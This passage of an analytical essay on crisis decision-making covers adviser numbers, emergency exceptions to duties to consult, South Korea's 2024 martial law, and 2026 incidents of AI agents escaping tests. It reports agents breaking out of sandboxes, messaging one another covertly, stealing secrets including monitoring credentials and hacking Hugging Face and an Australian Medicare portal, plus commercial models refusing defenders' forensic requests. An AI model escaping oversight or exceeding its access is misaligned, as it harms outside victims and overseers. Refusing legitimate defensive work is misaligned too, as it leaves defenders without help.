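If the delay from hearing each adviser takes away 2 points of accuracy, five advisers are best, slightly ahead of seven. If it takes away 5 points, the leader does best to hear one adviser and act. One adviser becomes the best choice above about 4.2 points, because the second and third advisers together add 8.4 points of accuracy. A leader who can hear several people at once loses less to delay for each adviser and can consult a larger circle.

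The last column covers the case where, on four questions out of five, all the advisers rely on the same report and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. They judge independently only on the fifth. Seven advisers then do just 3.5 points better than one. Even with the lower penalty for delay, a single adviser is best, because the second and third together add 1.7 points and the delay subtracts 4.

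Advisers can easily make the same mistake without noticing. In 1973, Israel's seven decision-makers depended on Zeira's account of what his analysts thought. Similarly, several AI advisers built on the same model might share its errors.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all advisers are equally good. Suppose a leader has one expert who is right 80% of the time and adds two generalists who are right 60% of the time. If the leader follows the majority, the chance of a correct decision falls to 74.4%, because the generalists sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right. The leader would do better to listen to all three and give the expert's view more weight.

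It also leaves out much of what good advisers do. They may suggest an option nobody had considered or point out that the leader is asking the wrong question, so extra advisers may be worth more than the table indicates. But a large circle can become too divided to settle on a policy. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* places decision-making groups on a scale from unified to fragmented, with groupthink as a danger for the cohesive ones. A leader whose advisers cannot agree may lose far more time than it takes to hear them.

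### When a small circle is right

A small circle makes sense when each hour of delay does serious harm and the leader can reverse the decision later. A fire commander who smells gas in an office block should clear the building before consulting an engineer, because staff can return to their desks if the alarm is false. A small circle also makes sense in a familiar emergency, where people have already worked out the response and the leader mainly has to start it. Secrecy can justify one too, if a leak would ruin the plan.

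A small circle is usually a mistake when the problem is new, the decision is hard to undo, and waiting would do little harm. Suez met all three conditions. Kennedy had far less time in October 1962 and still made time for argument.

When time really is short, the leader still has to choose whom to leave out. Suppose a president has seven advisers who share most of their errors, as in the last column of the table, and has time for only three. Replacing the seven with three who have separate sources of information would raise the chance of a correct decision from 73.5% to 78.4%, not counting the time saved. But the president has to know which advisers have separate sources, and that is much easier to find out before the crisis.

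## What happens when an emergency suspends a legal duty to consult?

Some laws require officials to consult certain people before acting, so leaders cannot always choose which advisers to leave out. An American agency must usually seek public comment on a new regulation, and a South Korean president must deliberate with the Cabinet before declaring martial law. Many such laws make an exception for emergencies because months of consultation could stop a government from responding in time, but officials can also use the exception to lawfully avoid people they would rather not hear.

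Some exceptions waive the duty to consult, some shorten the time for it, and some postpone it until after the decision. They also differ in who decides that there is an emergency, how long the exception lasts and who can review it. The table includes South Korea for contrast because its constitution keeps the duty in force in an emergency.

| Effect on the duty | Example | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
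|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waives it | US regulations issued with no invitation to comment | The agency | Until the agency changes the rule | Courts, after the rule takes effect |
| Postpones it | US regulations issued first, with comments afterwards | The agency | Until a further rule, which may never come | Courts, unless the further rule ends the case |
| Postpones it | Emergency consultation under the Endangered Species Act | The agency that wants to act | Until the emergency is under control | Wildlife officials, then courts |
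| Shortens it | US environmental reviews of energy projects since April 2025 | The president | One year, renewable | Congress and courts |
| Applies it only where possible | War Powers Resolution | The president | No set limit | Congress, since courts have mostly declined |
| Keeps it in force | Martial law in South Korea | The president, after Cabinet deliberation | Until the president lifts martial law | The National Assembly and courts |

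### Public comment on American regulations

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make or repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. It may skip these steps if it finds "good cause" to consider them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that the Act does not define good cause and that courts have treated it as essentially an emergency procedure. A 1947 government manual gives the typical case of an accident investigation showing that an air safety rule must change immediately.

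The agency decides for itself whether it has good cause, and need only publish its finding and brief reasons with the rule. It can then issue a final rule without asking for comments, or an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. A direct final rule gives outsiders more say, because the agency announces the date it will take effect and withdraws it if a serious objection arrives before then.

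The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,177 major rules, those with the largest economic effects, that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). Agencies issued 128 of these, or 11%, as interim or direct final rules without publishing a proposal first. They cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules.

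The yearly figures are some evidence that agencies save the exception for real emergencies. Agencies issued between two and ten of these rules in each year outside the pandemic, but 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. From 2023 the number was back in its earlier range. If officials had come to prefer working without public comment, it should have stayed higher.

The pandemic also shows why governments want such exceptions. Congress told the Small Business Administration to ignore the usual procedure when it set up the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small businesses money to cover payroll. The agency issued 30 interim rules for the program. If it had published each one as a proposal and waited for comments, many businesses might have run out of money before they could borrow any.

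In their hurry, agencies heard less from outsiders and published less analysis of their own. Only 18 of the 55 interim rules that responded to COVID-19 gave any information about economic effects, compared with 38 of the 41 interim rules issued before the emergency.

Agencies invited comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 interim rules, and when they later issued a final version, they nearly always documented that they had considered the comments. But they never issued a final version for 64 of the 116. Some of those rules covered temporary programmes and may have expired. For the others, the consultation never formally ended, while the rule stayed in force. Late comments may also persuade less since, according to Kruglanski, people who settle on an answer under pressure tend to hold on to it.

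Agencies can claim good cause without an emergency. They called comments "unnecessary" for 13 of the 82 rules, usually because a statute had already fixed what the rule must contain, and they often cited a legal deadline when nobody was in danger. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (1998) found that agencies had published about half of the 4,658 final actions of 1997 without a proposal, and that most of these seemed to concern administrative or technical matters. For 2003 to 2010, GAO (2012) put the share without a proposal at 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest. Part of the drop to 11% in the latest report may come from a narrower count, because GAO started this time from rules that agencies had labelled interim or direct final. GAO did not judge whether any of the claims were justified.

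### What has changed since 2025

The latest GAO figures end on the day Donald Trump returned to office. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found that 182 of about 600 final rules issued by six science agencies in the administration's first six months had skipped public comment. That 30% is no higher than the shares GAO found for 2003 to 2010, though the agencies and types of rule differ, so the count alone is weak evidence that agencies now skip comment more often.

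The reasons agencies give have changed more clearly. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, without public comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that an agency can normally skip comment on these grounds only if Congress or a court has already struck the rule down, leaving the agency no choice. They add that few agencies have used the argument so far. That same month, the Department of Energy repealed a definition that limited the flow of water from shower heads, a week after the president ordered it to. Its only explanation was that it was following his directive. The subject was not urgent, and the repeal had little practical effect because nearly all shower heads already met the old standard.

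Other exceptions do not require urgency. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared in March 2025 that efforts to control the border and immigration fall under the foreign affairs exception. A federal court later rejected a similar claim about a rule on immigration appeals, reasoning that the claim would have exempted practically every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

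Courts can review an agency's claim of good cause for skipping public comment only after the agency acts, which is often too late to matter. Coghlan (2025) explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that courts sometimes cancel rules issued without good cause. They are less likely to do so if the agency has since taken comments and issued a replacement, because the challenge may then be moot, leaving nothing to decide.

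In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim rule to extend oil and gas companies' deadlines for limiting methane. Environmental groups sued, arguing that an approaching deadline is not an emergency. The agency issued a final version in December, and the court dismissed the case without considering whether there had been good cause. The companies had their extension throughout. In a similar case over steel plants, the court combined the challenge to the interim rule with one to its replacement, so judges may still examine the agency's reasons.

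### Late consultation and short reviews

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before doing anything that may harm a protected species. A formal consultation can take 135 days. In a disaster or a national security emergency, the regulations allow an agency to consult informally, even by telephone, and to begin the formal process as soon as practicable once the emergency is under control. A fire crew can then cut a firebreak through the habitat of a rare plant on the same afternoon as the call. In the later consultation, wildlife officials can recommend ways to repair the damage, but it is too late to change the firebreak's route.

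This arrangement works for fires and floods because they end. In January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, and in April the Interior Department used it to shorten environmental reviews of energy projects. An assessment that used to take up to a year would take about 14 days, and a full environmental impact statement about 28 days instead of two years. The department also applied the emergency procedure for endangered species. The administration argued that an inadequate energy supply threatened the economy and national security, but the United States had produced a record amount of oil in 2024. A general wish for more energy also has no obvious end. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and he can veto a congressional resolution to end it.

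Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. That wording allows exceptions, and the president decides when they apply. The president must also report to Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves the action, end it after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. Courts have mostly declined to rule on disputes about the law. An exception makes sense if missiles are already in the air, but it would be hard to justify for Iran in February 2026, when Trump discussed the attack with his aides for sixteen days.

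Under all of these laws, the official who claims there is no time to consult is usually the one who would have had to consult. The claim may be true, but whether the duty applies then depends on the official's own sense of urgency, which Hermann thought mattered more than the actual time available.

### Five minutes in Seoul

South Korea's constitution has no such exception. According to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, the president must refer a declaration of martial law to the State Council (the cabinet), obtain the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, and notify the National Assembly without delay. The Assembly can then demand an end to martial law.

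On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol called six ministers to his office and told them what he planned. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports that he then called six more to reach the quorum for a Cabinet meeting. He began when four of them had arrived, which made exactly the 11 people required, counting Yoon himself. The other two could not get there in time, and he never told the remaining seven.

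The cabinet meeting on martial law began at 10:17pm and lasted five minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *That Night President's 'Notification'... Martial Law Cabinet Meeting Without Minutes*. The Japan Times (2024) reports that Song Mi-ryeong, the agriculture minister, learned what it was about by asking the person next to her. She testified that the president came in briefly and left, and that ministers heard him declare martial law on somebody's mobile phone. The interior ministry later asked for the minutes and received no record of what anybody had said (The Asia Business Daily's *MoIS*).

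It is unclear how much the ministers objected. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister, told parliament that everyone had raised concerns, according to VOA, and that he had suggested the meeting so that ministers could argue against the plan (The Asia Business Daily's *Han Deok-su*). But The Korea Times' *Cabinet members felt frozen with fear* (2025) reports that many ministers felt unable to oppose Yoon because they feared the military might surround them. Both accounts could be true of different ministers or different parts of the evening. By the time they gave these accounts, the ministers faced public anger and possible prosecution, which gave them reason to emphasise their objections.

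On 4 April 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. Its verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, rejected the argument that martial law was too political for judges to review. Yoon had blamed the opposition's repeated impeachment motions and budget cuts, but the court found that he could have answered these by ordinary constitutional means. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, a commentary by the Korean judge Hong, notes that the court required an actual crisis, not just a president's expectation or subjective sense of one. This is a much stricter test than American agencies face.

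The court also found that the meeting did not count as deliberation. Yoon had briefly explained his purpose to Han and nine other members, but he had not given them the details or a chance to state their opinions. He had also failed to obtain the signatures or notify the Assembly.

The criminal courts treated the duty to consult as a right that belongs to each minister. In January 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for infringing that right, resisting arrest and falsifying documents (The Korea Times' *Ex-president sentenced to 5 years in prison in first martial law-linked ruling* (2026)). In April, an appeals court raised the sentence to seven years, holding that Yoon had also violated the rights of the two ministers he had called too late for them to realistically reach the meeting. The Supreme Court upheld this judgment in July (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's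 Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). Inviting ministers too late for them to attend is therefore no defence in South Korea, although in most countries a leader could do this to narrow a meeting without officially excluding anybody.

Yoon is also appealing a life sentence for leading an insurrection. The court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

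Later rulings suggest that the legal duty did little to change Yoon's mind. In September 2026, an appeals court acquitted him of perjury over his testimony that he had always intended to hold a Cabinet meeting. The court thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). If so, the law brought four more people into the room, but he treated them as a way to reach the required number.

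In November, the Supreme Court partly overturned Han's conviction for helping the insurrection. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the majority did not treat Han's proposal to convene the Cabinet as proof that he wanted to help Yoon. The majority noted that the meeting could not have constrained the president, who went on television as soon as he had a quorum. Three justices dissented, arguing that Han had foreseen the meeting would become a pretext and had done nothing except fill the seats.

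Yoon created the ministers' shortage of time by calling them at the last moment. No outside event forced him to act that night, and the Cabinet can meet whenever the government needs it to, so lack of time does not explain what happened.

Martial law ended after about six hours because lawmakers got past the soldiers around the Assembly and voted against it. Yoon's ministers could only advise him, but the Assembly's vote obliged him to lift martial law. He had tried to prevent the vote and could still have ignored it, so the result also depended on citizens who resisted and on soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, as the Constitutional Court acknowledged.

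### Emergency powers for AI

Some state governors in the United States could use existing emergency laws in a crisis caused by AI. Many of these laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but also cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that legislators should limit these powers before such a crisis.

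Cato fears that growing alarm about AI will make people accept emergency powers before there is an emergency. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and proposes four reforms.

- A governor should need objective, verifiable findings to declare an AI emergency. They might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning should not be enough unless somebody independent has examined it.
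- The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each declaration should also have a fixed end date, and any renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
- Legislatures should list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated laws.

Cato's evidence comes mainly from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. These examples show that states found their old laws too loose, but not how often governors kept emergency powers after the danger had passed. GAO's figures for federal rules, which fell back after the pandemic, are more reassuring, but they cover regulations and not a governor's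 wider powers.

Cato answers the objection that emergencies require speed by arguing that a governor could still act in the first hours, and that its proposed limits apply mainly to what happens later. This is convincing for the vote and the end date, which don't delay the initial response, but less so for the independent findings. If a governor needs those findings before declaring an emergency, they are another required consultation, and in the first hours the company may be the only one that knows what its system has done. One solution would be to let the governor act on the company's warning and require the independent findings within a few days. How well that would work depends partly on how quickly an AI crisis unfolds.

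The South Korean case supports Cato's emphasis on the legislature. A governor could satisfy a duty to consult experts with a five-minute call, much as Yoon satisfied the quorum, but winning a legislative vote is harder. A legislature may still approve the declaration out of fear or party loyalty.

AI developers have written emergency clauses into their own safety rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to holding back models until it had suitable safeguards. But it could loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent and AI would help in the defence. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Unlike most emergency clauses, this one brings more people into the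 decision.

The October 2024 version contained a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. A company could face a careless competitor for years, so this exception, like the energy emergency, could last a long time.

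OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, shortened the review in an emergency but kept the same reviewers. An internal Safety Advisory Group assessed evidence about dangerous capabilities and advised the company's leaders. If a severe risk developed rapidly, the group could handle a report urgently while its chair arranged an immediate response with the leaders. This clause was meant to speed up the response to danger, whereas Anthropic's allowed the company to take a risk it would normally refuse.

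Both companies have since revised these documents. In the early versions, the company itself judged whether the situation was urgent enough, and the exception had no end date. Cato's proposals would not change that, because they limit what governors can do and leave a chief executive free to decide that a safety review has to be quick.

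## How much time would an AI crisis leave for consultation?

Emergency clauses usually let the people who are required to consult others decide whether there is time to do so. The time available in an AI crisis varies widely. People defending a city against missiles may have seconds. A company under attack from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, may have hours. A developer that discovers its agents did something forbidden last month has days or weeks to respond, while an industry debating whether to slow down has months. Several incidents in 2026 left detailed enough records to show how people used the time they had.

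### Seconds and minutes

Missile defence leaves the least time. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports a panel discussion about AI in command centres, where Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre of the United Arab Emirates, said response teams often had just 90 seconds to act against missiles and drones, so even a one-minute consultation would use up two-thirds of the time. In another example, operators delayed an interception because there were civilians below. They still had to use their judgment, but anyone else with a view on when to hold fire would have had to give it beforehand, in training or standing orders.

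Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warns in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that people could easily lose control of AI agents in financial markets too. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically suspended trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. The exchange had set up this mechanism in advance, so nobody had to approve the pause that afternoon.

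Crises this fast put leaders under real time pressure. They can take wide advice only beforehand, while they are writing the rules, much as American officials discussed an airlift for Berlin weeks before they needed one.

### Hours

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to Saturday 11 July through Monday 13 July.

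Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

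Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. But the commercial models they tried first refused to help, because the requests contained real attack code and the safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident. At the panel reported by Khaleej Times, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister similarly said that nobody has time to test systems during a crisis.

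When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it was already working with outside forensic specialists and had told law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

On 19 July, agents began taking over parts of OpenAI's research network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained control of a machine in the company's cloud. The damage grew every hour, so the responders were under time pressure.

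However, a company can stop a test with little loss and restart it later, so the responders had little reason to consult widely before acting. Judging by OpenAI's own account, its circle of counsel grew after the first hours. Teams from across the company reported to its executives, and outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike joined the investigation. OpenAI (2026) also says in its public updates that it regularly briefed its board's safety committee and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to assess the models' behaviour.

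California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that another run continued too long that autumn. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, an automatic stop would have ended the run about two hours earlier, and the reviewers could have consulted anyone they liked before restarting it.

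Some incidents move just as fast but do less harm, which leaves more time to think. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving agents that the company Trajectory Labs was using in a safety experiment. The agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, on the Russian technology site andreyex.ru, restates a report that Epoch AI set up a test address and a message line for the agents and received 36,411 requests and 487 messages within three hours. At about 200 requests a minute, nobody could have discussed each one. But because nothing valuable was at risk at the test address, Epoch AI's staff could study the agents instead of immediately shutting them out.

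### The warnings before July

OpenAI had only hours to respond on 19 July partly because it had not acted on earlier signs. According to its report, these began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving one another messages in an internal service for distributing software. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

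On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which the agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later.

The agents soon caused a second alarm by overloading the service, which crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders took it offline after finding that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

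OpenAI had 14 days after the first alert, almost as many as Eden had between hearing Challe's plan and the Israeli attack. But Eden knew he was making a decision and chose whom to exclude, whereas at OpenAI the matter seems not to have reached the people who could have called a wider meeting. According to the report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The theory that authority contracts in a crisis predicts that such a decision would move upwards, but this one stayed with the on-call staff, probably because nobody yet thought of the situation as a crisis.

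It is easy to judge those staff too harshly in hindsight, because on 27 June they were looking at odd behaviour inside OpenAI's own network, and no outside company was known to be in danger. The decision to resume tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, since responders knew by then that agents had taken over an internal service, and no outside deadline required the company to restart so soon. When OpenAI tightened its controls after the attack, it said it was doing so "at the cost of research velocity", so a longer stop would presumably have slowed research too. If so, the pressure came from the company's own wish to work quickly.

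OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so outside reviewers did not examine the advice of 27 June. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may decide to pause a test or notify those affected. These rules would bring more people into the decision while there is still time to consult them.

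Consulting the victim was also quick. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen passwords its responders had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them, and by the end of the day the two companies knew they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

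### Eighty-four days in Australia

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website on 18 June. While researching medical spending, it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on newspaper reports.

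The breach went unnoticed for most of that time. OpenAI found it while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and then took another 29 days to tell anybody in Australia.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports how Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Hugging Face case supports that lesson, because a conversation with the victim established the central fact within a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might also have had useful records.

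The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m., and the agency's staff first saw the message about 35 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs these events from documents released to parliament, reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but according to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days after that email.

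Nobody in this case was too hurried to consult. If anything, they should have felt more urgency, because the flaw had been open since June and somebody else could have used it. The documents show staff worrying about time in September, but because OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. A leader who restricts a meeting for that reason is responding to a publicity deadline, which the government could have discussed with the company.

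Australian officials could not consult anyone before 10 September because they didn't know about the breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. Governments may therefore have only as much time for consultation as the developer leaves them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that dated back to April, so at least three months passed between the first break-in and the disclosure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that an Israeli company, Irregular Security, oversaw tests that led to hacking incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for a mistake in setting up the safeguards, and said his company fixed the problem the same day. If so, the repair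 took very little of those three months. His explanation also suggests that time pressure can cause mistakes well before anyone has a crisis to manage.

### Do reporting deadlines help?

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The table compares these deadlines with the time people took in practice.

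| Case or rule | From event to detection | From detection to action or notice | Who decided or received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Minutes | Automatic five-second pause | The exchange, in advance |
| Missile and drone attacks on the UAE | Not known | Often 90 seconds in all | Operators |
| Agents in OpenAI's network, 19 July 2026 | Alert came during the intrusion | 5 hours 34 minutes | Incident responders |
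| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 (alleged) | Minutes | 2 hours | Human reviewers |
| Hugging Face attack, as seen by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day to tell the victim, 1 day to tell the public | Responders, then executives and outside experts |
| Medicare portal | About 55 days | About 29 days | OpenAI, which emailed a public inbox |
| California's law | No limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | State authorities |
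| New York's law, from 2027 | No limit | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | No limit | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |

OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would have missed even the longest of these deadlines. Fifteen days from 12 August would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email. But it is doubtful whether the laws would have covered the breach, because California's definition of a critical safety incident is mainly about death, injury and catastrophic risk.

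A reporting rule brings in outsiders once the developer knows what has happened, but it doesn't shorten the time before that. In the Medicare case, detection took almost twice as long as notification. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, but the attack had ended a week earlier. Better monitoring would have given both companies more time to consult than any reporting deadline could.

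A reporting rule could have helped in June if it had covered near misses as well as actual harm. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 27 June, when responders first linked the suspicious activity to the test, regulators would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But such a rule would produce many false alarms, and officials who check an inbox once a day might not read reports in time.

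### Months, and what developers rehearse

A company can pause its own work in a day. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations, and that OpenAI had paused work in August over cybersecurity risks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Because those incidents were weeks or months old, OpenAI's leaders could have sought advice about a pause long before they announced one.

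Slowing the whole race takes longer because rivals and governments have to agree, and most of the work is consultation. The time pressure here is mainly perceived. A company loses ground only if it stops work while people talk, though a chief executive like the one in Forethought's scenario may believe that each week of discussion gives a competitor another week's lead. The executive could spend two weeks hearing objections while training continues, unless the training itself looks dangerous. In that case, a two-week pause would delay the company by two weeks, a small part of a race that may last for years. A long pause could lose the company its lead if rivals really are close behind.

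Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports for Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They consider the most likely event to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They are looking for worst cases, but their main focus is educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws politicians turn to afterwards. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

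These exercises are evidence of what executives fear, but they do not show how leaders would use their time once an attack began. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, the event will not surprise the developers, so in Hermann's terms it would resemble the Berlin blockade more than a crisis. The developers now have months to decide who may stop a test at night, which outside experts to call and how to reach a foreign government without using a public inbox.

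The public would probably still be surprised, and so might many governments. An exercise about the political aftermath also involves executives, whereas on-call staff gave the advice not to stop the test on 27 June, and a cybersecurity team in Australia was the first to read OpenAI's email. To find out whether a warning would reach leaders in time to consult anyone, a company would have to start the exercise with people like these, well before the attack.

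## Does advice that arrives in seconds remove the reason to leave advisers out?

An AI system can give advice at any hour, without anyone having to reach an expert. OpenAI's responders could have consulted an AI system on the Sunday in July 2026 when agents were taking over part of the company's network. But faster advice helps a leader hear from more advisers only if getting the advice is what takes the time.

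### Where the minutes go

A leader who consults an adviser spends time waiting for the advice, reading or listening to it, checking whether to believe it, and arguing with it. The minister in the earlier example had 60 minutes, kept 20 for thought, and could hear four advisers at ten minutes each. Suppose each consultation involves four minutes of waiting while the adviser looks up figures, three of listening, one of checking and two of arguing. An AI system removes the waiting, so a consultation takes six minutes and the minister has time for six of them. But checking the officials takes only a minute because the minister has known them for years. If checking an unfamiliar system takes five minutes, each consultation takes ten minutes again, and the minister has time for only four.

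Waiting is often the least burdensome part of consulting advisers, because a leader can do something else in the meantime. American intelligence analysts took a night to assess Netanyahu's plan for Iran, but this did not delay Trump, who did not give the order for another two weeks.

A workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that checking an AI's advice could take longer than expected. Technology and regional experts discussed an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which a hypothetical AI assistant proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports that the experts immediately asked how the system worked, because they needed to know why it recommended an action before they could trust it. They also wanted to compare its advice with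 that of the people around the table. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that it could slow decisions down. This was one discussion of a system that didn't exist, and officials who had used the same assistant for a year might have fewer questions.

Later research suggests that the experts were right to ask. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking each question five times. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary, so a government could probably get steadier answers. But a president who checked a recommendation by asking again would often get a different one.

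AI advice that comes with an explanation does not necessarily save time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions with and without explanations. People took much longer to decide when given an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only once the full text had appeared, and their decisions were no more accurate. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest among those who saw only the prediction.

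### Using AI advice in a hurry

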